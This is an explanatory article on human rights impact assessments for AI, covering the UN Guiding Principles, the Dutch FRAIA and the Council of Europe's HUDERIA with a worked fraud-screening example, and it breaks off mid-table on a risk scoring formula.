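# Human rights impact assessment for AI: the Dutch FRAIA and the Council of Europe's HUDERIA

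## Human rights due diligence and how it reached AI

A human rights impact assessment is a structured study of how a project or system may affect people's rights and what its owner should do about it. Before the system goes into use and while it runs, assessors try to establish whose rights it may harm, how badly, and whether it should go ahead. Two related assessments are better known. An environmental impact assessment covers a project's environmental effects, and the law requires one before the authorities approve certain projects. EU data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation starts high-risk processing of personal data.

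The Dutch government has produced a human rights assessment for AI called the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), and the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, has produced one called HUDERIA. Much of the vocabulary in this field, however, comes from a United Nations text about companies.

### The UN Guiding Principles

John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights from 2005 to 2011, developed the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. The 31 principles, each with a commentary, rest on three pillars:

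- States have a duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, companies included, through laws, regulation and courts.
- Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights: they should avoid infringing them and should address the harms in which they are involved.
- People whose rights a company has harmed should have access to an effective remedy, in court or outside it.

The text creates no new obligations in international law. It sets a standard of conduct that companies are expected to meet even where national law is weaker, while legal liability remains a matter for national law. Under the commentary to Principle 11, funding schools or promoting free speech "does not offset a failure to respect human rights" in a company's own operations.

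### The due diligence cycle

Human rights due diligence is how a company meets this responsibility. Principle 17 gives it four parts: assessing impacts, acting on the findings, tracking the results, and communicating what the company has done. It is ongoing because risks change as the business and its surroundings change. It should also start early, since contract terms can already raise or lower the risk.

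Principle 18 covers assessment. A company studies the human rights situation where it will operate, identifies who may be affected, lists the relevant rights and projects how its activity could harm those people. The aim is to understand "specific impacts on specific people". The assessment considers all internationally recognised rights, so a company should not assume from the start that only privacy is at stake. It should draw on human rights expertise and consult the people at risk directly, allowing for language and other barriers. If it cannot reach them, it may turn to independent experts and human rights defenders. It should repeat the assessment before entering a market, launching a product or making another major decision, when the political situation shifts, and periodically in between.

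Under Principle 19, a company should make someone at the right level responsible for each problem and give them a budget and the authority to act. What the company should do depends on how it is involved in the harm, and Principle 22, on remediation, makes the same distinction. Principle 19 also considers the company's "leverage", meaning its ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm.

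| The company's involvement | Action | Remedy for harm already done |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop or prevent it | Provide a remedy or cooperate in one |
| It contributes to the harm | Stop or prevent its contribution, and use leverage to reduce the rest | Provide a remedy or cooperate in one |
| A business relationship links its operations, products or services to the harm | Use leverage or build it; failing that, consider ending the relationship | No duty to provide one, though the company may help |

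Under Principle 20, the company tracks whether its response works, using numerical and qualitative indicators and feedback from the people affected, which can come through a complaints channel. Under Principle 21, which covers communication, companies whose activities carry risks of severe harm should report formally, with enough information for outsiders to judge whether the response was adequate. Publishing that information should not put anyone in danger. Remediation is somewhat separate from these four parts because it concerns harm that has already happened. Even a company with good procedures may need it.

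### Severity, and whose risk counts

Under Principle 24 of the United Nations text, a company that cannot address every harm at once should begin with those that are most severe or that delay would make irreparable. In that text, severity depends on how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it affects (scope), and whether they can be restored to where they were ("irremediable character").

One reason for this order is that some harms can't be remedied later. A benefits office can repay money it wrongly withheld, although the family may have gone hungry in the meantime. But nobody can give back the years a dissident spent in prison after a platform handed their messages to the police. The company judges severity relative to the other impacts it has found, and there is no cut-off below which it may ignore a harm.

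Human rights due diligence often identifies different risks from ordinary business risk management. *Guidance on Human Rights Impact Assessment of Digital Activities* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020) describes a scenario in which a bank scores borrowers with an algorithm, using its own customer data and data it has bought. If the model wrongly rejected a few hundred applicants from a small minority, the bank's losses would be minor. It would lose some interest and perhaps face a fine or a week of bad press. A human rights assessment would leave out those losses and consider the discrimination against the applicants, as well as the effect on their children, whose care may suffer when a parent cannot borrow. The commentary on Principle 17 allows companies to include human rights due diligence in their general risk systems, but only if they go beyond risks to the company and include risks to rights-holders.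 The difference matters most when the people harmed are few or poor, or have no way to put pressure on the company.

### From the cycle to an assessment

The UN Guiding Principles call for due diligence but, as Kernell and Veiberg point out, not specifically for a human rights impact assessment. The assessment is one of several due diligence tools. It has a fixed scope, such as one product entering one country, and describes the situation at one point in time, whereas due diligence is ongoing and covers the whole company.

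The *HRIA Guidance and Toolbox* (2016), published by Denmark's national human rights institution, the Danish Institute for Human Rights, gave human rights impact assessment a widely applicable form. It divides the work into five phases and lists ten criteria for judging the result. The institute's later guidance for digital products, by Kernell and Veiberg, keeps this structure. Assessors first plan and scope the study, then collect data and analyse the context, and then analyse the impacts, including their severity. Next they design measures to prevent, mitigate and remedy harm, and finally they report and evaluate. They try to avoid a harm before they try to reduce it, and compensation does not count as mitigation. Consultation continues through all five phases.

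Half of the criteria concern process: participation, non-discrimination, empowerment, transparency and accountability. The others concern content, such as whether the assessors used international human rights standards as their benchmark. The sample questions are useful to anyone judging a finished report, and include whether the severity ranking reflects the views of the people at risk and, if not, whether the assessors explained why. Kernell and Veiberg also warn against the common mistake of a company treating its human rights work as done once the report is finished.

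Facebook's assessment in Myanmar was an early test of the method on a technology company. The company had no staff, offices or data in the country, but about 20 million people there used its platform, roughly as many as used the internet. Facebook hired the consultancy BSR, which wrote *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). Between May and September 2018, BSR's staff read company documents, interviewed employees and visited Myanmar twice, once to take part in dialogues that Facebook managed and once independently. They consulted around 60 people, including activists, civil society groups, start-ups and government representatives.

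BSR ranked the impacts by scale, scope and remediability, and also by likelihood, Facebook's closeness to the harm, and its leverage. Security ranked highest because users were spreading hate speech and misinformation to incite violence. Land rights and labour rights, which assessors often identify at other companies, were not among the priorities. BSR's recommendations included a stand-alone human rights policy, similar assessments in other high-risk markets, and a Myanmar edition of Facebook's report on content enforcement.

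The report has clear limits as evidence about Facebook's conduct. Facebook paid for it and commented before the final version, though BSR kept editorial control. BSR did not try to determine whether the company's policies worked in practice. The assessment also came late. Under Principle 18, it should have taken place before market entry where possible, but BSR was still working on it when a UN fact-finding mission concluded in August 2018 that the security forces' alleged crimes, notably in Rakhine State, warranted criminal investigation.

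In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (2018), Facebook's Alex Warofka accepted the finding that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough". Press reports treated this as a confession. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, disputed that reading and called the report "anodyne". Facebook (2018) also agreed to publish more enforcement data and said it had acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of that year. This is a form of tracking, but the count cannot show how much hate speech remained or whether anyone was safer.

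### What had to change for AI

The Myanmar study assessed Facebook's presence in one country. The algorithmic ranking of posts was part of the background, and automated moderation was part of the proposed remedy. An assessment of an AI system has to start from the system itself, and several practices of the older method no longer work when it does.

Practitioners modelled human rights assessment on the environmental and social assessment of large projects with what Kernell and Veiberg call "physical footprints", so they were used to starting from a place. The assessor of a mine can mark the affected area on a map and visit the villages inside it. Software has no such physical boundary, so assessors have to set the scope themselves by product, geography and stage of the product's life.

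So they may not know whom to consult. Some of the people at risk never use the system, such as those who suffer violence offline after someone shares their personal details online. Kernell and Veiberg accept representatives and proxies in such cases, but tell assessors to check whether these people can legitimately speak for the group. They add that an online survey will miss anyone who cannot afford internet data. Proxies are better than no consultation, but their accounts are weaker evidence than testimony from the people at risk, and careful assessors will state in their report which they have.

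Effects also change after release. A developer sells video-editing software for making commercials, and political groups use it to distort what their opponents have said. Studying only the intended use would not have revealed this. Kernell and Veiberg therefore want companies to revisit their findings whenever the scale, use, market or law changes, though a full new assessment is not always necessary.

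The last difference is legal. In the UN Guiding Principles, the company is a private actor, or at most one that a state owns. Principles 4 to 6 cover the state as an owner of companies, a contractor for services and a customer. But a welfare agency that runs its own algorithm is part of the state, so human rights law binds it directly. Kernell and Veiberg extend their advice to public bodies that buy and use digital systems. This works well enough for finding harms, but it doesn't address whether the law permits the interference at all, which a public authority has to establish.

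### Two lines of descent

HUDERIA derives in part from the UN Guiding Principles. A footnote in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) attributes its idea of severity to the Principles, the UN human rights office and the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI. The original proposal, the Alan Turing Institute's *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, submitted in September 2021, aimed to combine human rights due diligence with methods of assuring that AI projects are trustworthy.

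HUDERIA probably also drew on the Danish Institute's work. HUDERIA's five criteria for consultation are engagement, equality and the prohibition of discrimination, empowerment, transparency, and accountability. They nearly match the institute's five process criteria, in the same order and partly in the same words, though the passage does not credit the institute.

The Council of Europe also changed what it borrowed. In HUDERIA, scope includes how long an impact lasts, and priorities depend on probability as well as severity, much as they did for BSR. Users also consider early on whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, a step with no close counterpart in the corporate part of the UN Guiding Principles.

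FRAIA originated outside the field of business and human rights. Scholars at Utrecht University wrote it for the Dutch interior ministry. Its core is a proportionality test, a test from constitutional and European rights law of whether an interference with a right is suitable, necessary and outweighed by its aim. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), the English edition of version 1, lists the frameworks to which its opening part relates. They are Dutch and EU instruments on policy-making, auditing, ethics, non-discrimination, good administration and data protection, and none comes from business and human rights.

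The literature list in the explanatory document for version 2 of FRAIA, in *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), includes works on European human rights law and an entry for HUDERIA, but not the UN Guiding Principles. The document suggests that teams could borrow HUDERIA's process for consulting stakeholders. Any influence of the Principles on FRAIA is therefore indirect. Influence through HUDERIA cannot explain FRAIA's core, the proportionality test, because FRAIA already had that test in 2021, three years before the Council of Europe adopted HUDERIA.

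The two traditions treat grave harm differently because of their different origins. In FRAIA, the more serious the interference, the stronger the justification has to be, whereas companies following the UN Guiding Principles use severity to decide which harm to deal with first. Gerards and colleagues illustrate FRAIA's approach with an algorithm that uses data on people's sexual behaviour to decide whether they may donate blood. They class this as a serious interference with privacy, but the authority may still go ahead if weighty public interests support doing so and the authority has looked carefully at whether the algorithm works and whether something less intrusive would do.

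The two traditions have since come into contact over the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires of certain users of high-risk AI. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights (DIHR) wrote *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* particularly for public authorities. They thank Iris Muis and Julia Straatman, two of FRAIA's Utrecht authors, for their input.

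## Carrying out the Dutch assessment, FRAIA

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay large sums. It chose which applications to check using a risk model that raised the scores of applicants without Dutch nationality. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The Interior Ministry commissioned FRAIA against this background. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Utrecht University tried it out in early 2021 with four public bodies, including the tax authority. Version 1 came out later in 2021 and version 2 in February 2026.

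### Team and sessions

FRAIA is a form that a project team fills in together. It covers both AI systems and simple decision rules, and is meant for algorithms that have direct legal effects on people or organisations, or that influence how the government categorises them. Gerards and colleagues want at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer on the team. They recommend that four to seven people meet in one room, with someone to lead the discussion.

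*Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), the form's explanatory document, contains further practical advice. At least two people present should understand the technology well enough to question it, so that the team doesn't depend on one colleague's account. The discussion leader should have no stake in the project. Someone types the answers on a shared screen, and when the team cannot answer a question, it records an action point and who is responsible for it. Interest groups or citizens' representatives can join the sessions or give their views separately.

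The form suggests five hours for the assessment. The team spends two hours on Parts 1 and 2, and another two on Part 3 and the start of Part 4. The lawyer then looks up the relevant law, and the team meets for a final hour to complete Part 4 and the closing part. The explanatory document suggests six hours, ideally with a week or two between sessions. The assessment should take place before the algorithm goes into use and while the team can still change the design.

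### Parts 1 to 3: why, what and how

In Part 1 the team writes down the problem, the goal, and the public values that the algorithm may serve or harm. The goal has to be specific because the team will later judge the algorithm against it. For example, "protecting national security" is too vague on its own, but automated analysis of indicators of terrorism risk at certain locations is specific enough. The team also names who is responsible for the algorithm and outlines how the organisation could stop using it.

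Some answers in Part 1 rule out using the algorithm. If the EU AI Act prohibits the system, the organisation may not use it. The same applies if the algorithm will interfere with people's lives or freedom and no law clearly provides for the task it supports, or if the organisation cannot properly assign responsibility for it.

Part 2 covers the algorithm and its data. If people wrote the rules, the team examines where the rules came from and what assumptions they contain. If the system learned from data, the team checks whether the training data resemble the cases it will handle. Indicators that look sensible can still introduce bias. For example, an organisation that estimates the risk of disability from gaps in employment will give higher scores to women, who tend to take longer leave when they have children. The team also decides how to measure quality, what result is good enough, and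 what happens to people when the algorithm makes a mistake. When several algorithms feed into one another, the team answers Part 2 for each of them, starting with the last in the chain.

Part 3 is about how staff will use the output. The team considers whether a caseworker can depart from it and knows enough to do so, and how staff and the people affected can report problems. It lists the groups affected and any opt-out they have. It also considers whether the organisation might later use the algorithm for something else, as when an employer installs an entry system for security and then uses it to catch people who arrive late. Finally, the team considers broader effects on society. For example, one government chatbot may do little harm, but replacing staff with chatbots everywhere could damage the relationship between citizens and the state.

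### Part 4: fundamental rights

The team begins by brainstorming which rights the algorithm could harm or protect, then narrows the list to those it will realistically affect. The team should always consider equal treatment, data protection, and procedural rights, including good administration. As a rule of thumb, Gerards and colleagues suggest adding one or two rights relevant to the policy area. For instance, an algorithm that searches social media for calls to riot readily affects freedom of expression and the right to demonstrate.

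Next, the lawyer checks whether specific legislation or case law already governs the impact on each right. Relevant legislation includes the AI Act, equal treatment law and data protection law, which may require a DPIA. If the legislation or case law sets concrete criteria, the team applies them. If those criteria settle whether the interference is justified, the team can skip the grading and go straight to the closing part. It can also skip the grading if there is no negative impact.

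Unequal treatment that falls outside the General Equal Treatment Act may still conflict with Article 1 of the Dutch constitution, and in that case the team has to continue with the general test.

The team grades an infringement by judging how important the affected aspect of the right is and how far the algorithm restricts it. An aspect is more important the closer it is to values such as autonomy, dignity and equality. To judge the restriction, the team considers how much of the right would remain, whether the damage would be permanent, and whether staff could easily correct the output. A limited effect on a less important aspect is light, and a far-reaching effect on an aspect close to those values is serious. Mixed cases will often be medium.

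In version 1, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations illustrated the scale with Covid-19 measures. It classed a full lockdown enforced with fines as a serious interference with freedom of movement, and a duty to notify the authorities of an event as a light one. The ministry acknowledged that no grade is objectively right, so the team should write down its reasons.

The grade determines how strict the rest of the test is. A serious interference is proportionate only if the algorithm is likely to be very effective and no other measure is possible. For a light interference, a small improvement may be enough, and the team need not research alternatives as thoroughly.

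The team then tests effectiveness by judging how likely the algorithm is to achieve the goals from Part 1. Under question 4.4.2, it decides whether using the algorithm is reasonable, given that likelihood and the seriousness of the interference. If the answer is no, the team stops Part 4 and rethinks the proposal.

If the answer is yes, the team tests necessity. It looks for ways of reaching the goals that would harm rights less, and for changes that would make the algorithm less intrusive. It also records the risks that would remain after those changes. Question 4.5.4 is the second point at which the team has to rethink its plan if the answer is "no".

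### Closing and advice

Lawyers may notice that Part 4 lacks two steps of the usual proportionality test. The legal basis is in Part 1, and the final weighing of interests is in Part 5. (The instructions for Part 4 still refer to a section 4.6, which does not exist.)

In Part 5, the team lists the interests that the algorithm serves and those that it harms, and considers how concrete and weighty they are. These include costs, efficiency, environmental effects and individual interests that are not fundamental rights. Gerards and colleagues admit that nobody can weigh them entirely rationally, because interests such as privacy and cost savings are hard to compare.

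A FRAIA produces written advice on whether to use the algorithm and on what conditions. The responsible official or politician receives this advice with a list of the remaining risks, then makes the decision and has to deliberately accept or reject those risks. Anyone judging a completed FRAIA should therefore look for the decision as well as the form.

### What changed from version 1

In version 1, the rights part had seven steps and the grades were colours. Version 2 keeps most of the steps, though some have moved.

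| Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the fundamental right | Section 4.1 |
| 2. Check specific legislation | Section 4.2, which adds a question on case law |
| 3. Grade seriousness: red, yellow or green | Section 4.3: serious, medium or light |
| 4. State the objectives | Taken from Part 1 |
| 5. Test suitability | Section 4.4 |
| 6. Test necessity | Section 4.5 |
| 7. Balance the interests | Part 5 |

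Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) gives practical experience and the AI Act as the reasons for the update. Icons now mark the questions that correspond to the Act's own fundamental rights assessment. Most of the explanation is now in a separate document, after users found the original long and daunting. Version 1 had 57 questions and version 2 has 68 before the closing part, but many of the old questions combined several, and few teams will need to answer every question in version 2. Organisations do not have to redo assessments they made with version 1.

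### A worked case: predicting benefit fraud

The ministry's edition of version 1 includes a fictitious case about an algorithm that predicts social security fraud. The case covers three rights in turn and refers the first, data protection, to the DPIA.

The second is the prohibition of indirect discrimination based on national origin. Discrimination is indirect when a rule looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The algorithm would lead inspectors to check certain groups sooner, which could stigmatise them, so the interference is rated red. The objectives are to combat fraud, use public money well and work efficiently. The algorithm passes the suitability test, and it passes the necessity test if the authority takes mitigating measures. It fails the final balancing because even with those measures a protected group could suffer heavy stigma, which the benefits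 do not outweigh.

The third is the right to an effective remedy. People may find it harder to know exactly what to contest, but they can still challenge a decision, and the authority explains the procedure. The interference is therefore rated green, and the algorithm passes.

The case shows that a useful algorithm can still fail, and that good appeal procedures do not make up for discrimination. It is less helpful on evidence, because the sample answers on suitability and necessity read "yes, because" followed by dots. The reader does not learn what would show that the algorithm finds fraud or that a milder method would not work.

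Under version 2 the same case could go differently. The team might already reject the algorithm under equal treatment law, or at question 4.4.2 or 4.5.4, since both questions take into account how serious the interference is. If it did not, the discrimination would be weighed together with every other interest, including efficiency, whereas version 1 had a separate verdict for each right. A team can keep sight of the affected group by writing a separate conclusion for each right in its advice.

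### The pilots

In 2023 the Interior Ministry paid for pilots to promote FRAIA and collect feedback. Straatman and colleagues describe fifteen cases, all from organisations that had volunteered. Eight came from municipalities, and the others included the tax authority, the military police and two provinces. The ministry had first invited only municipalities, but too few applied.

The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days, and groups ranged from three to twenty people. Very small groups sometimes lacked the knowledge to ask critical questions. In large groups, a few people did the talking, and one participant did not understand why they had to be there. The researchers recommend groups of four to eight people.

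Participants valued hearing from colleagues in other fields, and those who had been sceptical were pleasantly surprised. But they found the process slow and some of the questions unclear, and often couldn't tell when an answer was good enough. Several organisations wanted a quick scan to find out whether they needed a FRAIA. The researchers worried about box-ticking, where a team writes whatever will get the algorithm approved.

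Straatman and colleagues do not report that any organisation changed or stopped its algorithm because of a pilot. They do say that some discussions raised ethical problems serious enough to take back to the people responsible, even though no fundamental right was at stake. Almost all the algorithms already existed or were in use, which left less room for changes. Utrecht University did not, in principle, see the completed forms, which made it harder to follow up.

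The people who ran the pilots were not independent. Utrecht University wrote FRAIA, guided eight of the fifteen cases and helped evaluate them. Iris Muis is an author of both the tool and the report. The other facilitator, Rijks ICT Gilde, is part of the ministry that commissioned FRAIA. The report also acknowledges that volunteers were likely to be well disposed and unlikely to bring their most controversial algorithms. The pilots are good evidence that willing teams find the conversation useful, but they provide very little evidence about whether FRAIA protects anyone's rights. The complaints are credible because the researchers had little reason to exaggerate them.

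In Government.nl's interview *FRAIA in Action*, Julia Straatman said that the assessment often remains a one-off exercise. She gave Rotterdam as a better example. The city does a pre-scan for every algorithm, and a named person signs off the FRAIA results and is accountable for them.

### What completed assessments look like

Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, did not help develop FRAIA, although the Interior Ministry commissioned their study too. They read ten completed version 1 assessments from five public bodies and checked whether each answer addressed its question and gave reasons. Four were of high quality. The other six had many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords.

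In the rights part, 46% of the answers were rated complete and 35% incomplete. Teams most often fell short on necessity, because they had not looked into alternatives or mitigating measures. In three of the ten assessments it was not clear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve, which makes necessity almost impossible to judge. Teams also tended to describe effects from the organisation's point of view when the question was about citizens.

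A lack of expertise probably explains much of this. The same organisations supplied six privacy assessments, all reasonable to excellent. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist. Interviewees said mixed teams worked well in the earlier parts but were less useful in the rights part, where people quickly fell back on their own interests.

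The ministry approached dozens of organisations but obtained only ten assessments, which are too few to generalise from. The consultants also could not check whether the answers were true. Still, their findings raise a doubt about version 2's timetable, which leaves one hour for grading, effectiveness, necessity and the whole closing part. The lawyer's prior research helps, but a team facing a serious interference should probably plan for more time.

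### General-purpose AI

FRAIA is hard to apply to general-purpose AI, such as the language model behind a chatbot. A public body usually buys such a model ready-made and cannot find out what data the supplier trained it on or what biases it has. The body therefore cannot give good answers to many of the questions in Part 2.

The lack of a single purpose is a more serious problem, because the team tests effectiveness and necessity against the goal in Part 1. If staff can use a model for anything from drafting letters to summarising case files, the team cannot say whether it works or whether something less intrusive would do.

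Gerards and colleagues advise teams to define specific uses, each with its own goal, and consider how to keep staff to them. The team should also request documentation from the supplier and, if possible, invite it to the sessions. Since the model will have some bias, the team concentrates on the bias that appears in the output and how to address it. This makes an assessment possible, but the result holds only for the uses the team has defined. If staff start using the same model to advise on benefit claims, they need a new assessment.

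### Whether Dutch bodies have to use it

FRAIA does not appear to be compulsory for Dutch public bodies, despite pressure from parliament. In 2022 the House of Representatives passed a motion asking the government to require a FRAIA before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. According to Blijden and colleagues, a 2023 motion asked for all high-risk algorithms in central government to undergo a FRAIA and appear in the Algorithm Register, the government's public list of algorithms. That year the responsible minister of state also promised the Senate that human rights assessments of AI would take place and the results would be public.

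The cabinet agreed that new high-risk government algorithms should undergo a human rights assessment, but Straatman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that organisations were not obliged to use FRAIA. In December 2025 the Interior Ministry was still only recommending it, while exploring whether to make an assessment more binding for certain types of algorithm. The AI Act's assessment duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, organisations will be able to use a method other than FRAIA.

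It is unclear how many completed assessments the public can read. The ministry encourages organisations to publish them in the Algorithm Register. But Blijden and colleagues obtained their ten only by promising not to identify the organisations, which suggests that many public bodies are reluctant to make their assessments public.

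## Carrying out a HUDERIA assessment

The Council of Europe developed HUDERIA alongside a treaty, the Framework Convention, but only the treaty creates legal obligations.

### The treaty and its reach

Article 16, the only article in the treaty's Chapter V, obliges each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of a system's context, how severe and probable its impacts are and, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake. They must continue throughout the system's life and include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Each party must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Article 16 does not prescribe a method, so a state can comply without using HUDERIA.

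The treaty binds its parties and places no direct duties on companies. It applies in full to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For other private firms, each party must address the risks but can choose how. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, records differing declarations on this point. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private firms, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". A company's duties therefore depend on the law where it operates.

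The treaty does not yet appear to be in force. It had 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June 2026, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the Dutch register lists no other ratification. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty takes effect about three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must be by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs all three of those ratifications.

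HUDERIA has no legal effect of its own. The Council of Europe describes it as voluntary guidance and not an aid to interpreting the treaty. Completing an assessment therefore does not prove that a state has met Article 16. Organisations may use all or part of HUDERIA and may change the order of its four elements.

### COBRA: deciding whether to go on

The first element is context-based risk analysis, or COBRA. It begins with scoping, in which a team of technical and non-technical members describes the system's purpose, its data, the setting in which it will operate and how much people will intervene. The team also identifies who may be affected and who is responsible for what. Much of this information is already in documents such as the business case.

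The team then looks for risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. The Council of Europe provides a list of questions for each of three contexts.

| Context | Subjects of the questions | An example of a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Sector, number of people affected, duration of effects, past discrimination, children | A hiring tool trained on an employer's past decisions repeats the discrimination in them |
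| Design and development | Alternatives to AI, data quality, security, explainability, testing | Police use a face recognition system built for logging in to pick out petty criminals at a concert |
| Deployment | Staff training, degree of automation, misuse, effects on the staff themselves | Staff supervise the system on paper but in practice accept whatever it proposes |

Next, the team maps the possible impacts. A further resource describes 17 areas of concern, from physical integrity to the rule of law, with typical AI risks and the relevant treaty articles for each. Another matches these areas to sectors. The team also records beneficial impacts, because a system that hands out benefits can discriminate. The team then makes a first estimate of each harm's scale, scope, reversibility and probability.

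COBRA ends with triage. If the impacts are insignificant or unlikely, the team can end the assessment. If the system is incompatible with respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the organisation should not build or use it, and the assessment also ends. Systems with serious potential impacts go on to the other elements.

To decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks, the team considers the Council's "zero questions". Would existing methods solve the problem better, and what risk does AI add? Will the system do what its owner needs? Are its effects fair across groups, and are the data good enough? Does the organisation have the people and money to control the risks? How might someone misuse the system?

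The zero questions are useful because they come before anyone has argued about safeguards, when dropping the project is still easy. But the triage has two weaknesses. The Council gives no test for when a system is incompatible with human rights, so a team could treat incompatibility as one more item to weigh against the benefits. Triage also usually comes before consultation, so a project team can classify its own system as low-risk and close the assessment without speaking to anyone the system affects.

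### Consulting the people affected

The second element, stakeholder engagement, is optional and has five steps. How much of it a team does should depend on the risks identified in COBRA.

The first step is stakeholder analysis, in which the team works out which groups the system may affect and which may influence it. It gives particular attention to people who face disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable, or have little say over the system. The second step is "positionality reflection", in which team members consider how their background, education and institution limit what they notice. A team of salaried officials, for example, may not realise what a two-week delay in payment means to someone without savings. If the team finds such a gap, it can look for the missing views or bring in an outside expert.

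The team then sets objectives for the consultation and chooses a method that suits the people it wants to reach, considering its budget, the time available and whether those people have internet access. Finally, it carries out and documents the consultation.

### Assessing and mitigating the harms

The third element, the risk and impact assessment, repeats the COBRA mapping in more depth and is mainly for systems with significant risks. The team first works out how each harm could happen and looks for harms it has missed. It then rates the four variables again, using what it has learned from the consultation.

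To judge scale, the team considers who would suffer the harm most acutely. Scope covers the number of people affected, the duration, the "level of exposure" (the proportion of a group that the system harms) and any cumulative effect when other organisations run similar systems. A harm is often less reversible for people with fewer resources, because undoing it takes them more effort. The team can estimate probability from data, expert judgement or both.

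The fourth element is the mitigation plan. It uses a "mitigation hierarchy", an idea from environmental assessment, with four levels in order of preference:

1. Avoid the harm by changing the system or the plans for it at the outset.
2. Mitigate the harm, that is, make it smaller.
3. Restore the people affected to a situation similar or equivalent to their earlier one.
4. Compensate them, where the other options are neither possible nor effective.

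The first two levels matter most before launch. Once people have suffered harm, several levels may apply at once. The plan names who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, sets out how people can obtain a remedy. To seek one, they need clear information about the system, since they cannot easily contest a decision without knowing that an algorithm had a part in it.

At this point the team can return to the zero questions. It also plans repeated reviews until the organisation retires the system. It may need to do a new assessment after a serious incident or a change in the data, the law or people's behaviour.

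### A worked example with invented numbers

FRAIA's fictitious fraud case has no error figures, so the following example uses invented ones. A welfare agency wants to use a model to screen 100,000 claimants for fraud. A flag suspends payment until a caseworker has investigated. In a trial, the model wrongly flags 1,500 people.

| Group | Claimants | Wrongly flagged | Level of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
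| Minority | 8,000 | 600 | 7.5% |
| Everyone else | 92,000 | 900 | About 1% |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,500 | 1.5% |

The team rates the scale of the harm as serious because many claimants have no savings and may miss the rent if a payment is suspended. For claimants with savings, a suspended payment is an inconvenience.

*Scope.* The main problem is that errors fall disproportionately on the minority, which the overall error rate of 1.5% doesn't show. The minority makes up 8% of claimants but 40% of those wrongly flagged, and its members are almost eight times as likely as other claimants to be flagged by mistake. At the other claimants' rate, the model would have wrongly flagged about 78 minority claimants instead of 600. Duration also matters because, if the agency runs the model every year with the same results, there will be 4,500 wrong flags in three years, and some people may be flagged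 repeatedly.

The Council defines exposure as low when the system harms a small fraction of a group and high when it harms a very large fraction, with no cut-off between them, so 7.5% might count as low. But the Council also wants teams to find out whether some groups face higher exposure than others, and here one clearly does. The team should report each group's rate as well as the ratio between the rates.

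*Reversibility.* The harm is only partly reversible. The agency can pay the missing money later, but it cannot easily undo an eviction, and people with few resources will find it harder to recover from debt.

*Probability.* Each claimant has a 1.5% chance of being wrongly flagged, but the model will almost certainly wrongly flag somebody. The team has already counted the 1,500 people under scope, so entering 1.5% as the probability would count the same fact twice and understate the risk. The main uncertainty is how often a suspended payment leads to an eviction.

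The team now turns to mitigation. The obvious measure is to have a caseworker check each flag before any payment stops. Suppose these checks catch 80% of the wrong flags in both groups. Then 300 people would still lose their payments wrongly, 120 from the minority (1.5%) and 180 others (about 0.2%). That is far fewer people than before, but the discrimination remains, because minority claimants are still almost eight times as likely as others to lose their payments wrongly.

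The team therefore advises against launching this version. It recommends that a flag never stop a payment by itself, and that the developers find out which data produce the gap and test a revised model. It also compares the model with random checks, which do not single out a group, and with the caseworkers' existing methods. To do this, it needs to know how many real fraud cases the model finds that the other methods miss, which the trial has not yet shown. If the developers can't close the gap, the answer to the zero question about fairness is no, and the agency should drop the model.

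If a revised version goes ahead, the plan also covers the remaining mistakes. The agency tells people that a model flagged them and how to object. When a flag was wrong, the agency quickly pays what it owes, removes the flag from the person's file and compensates them for costs such as late fees. It monitors errors by group and reopens the assessment if the gap returns.

### From a scoring formula to free choice

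The team in the example never combined its four ratings into one result. An early version of HUDERIA would have done this for it. The Council's ad hoc committee on AI, which worked from 2019 to 2021, had its policy group commission a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In that proposal, the Alan Turing Institute calculated a "risk index number" for each potential harm by adding three scores:

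**risk index number = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood**

| Score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 1 (moderate or minor) | 4 (catastrophic) |
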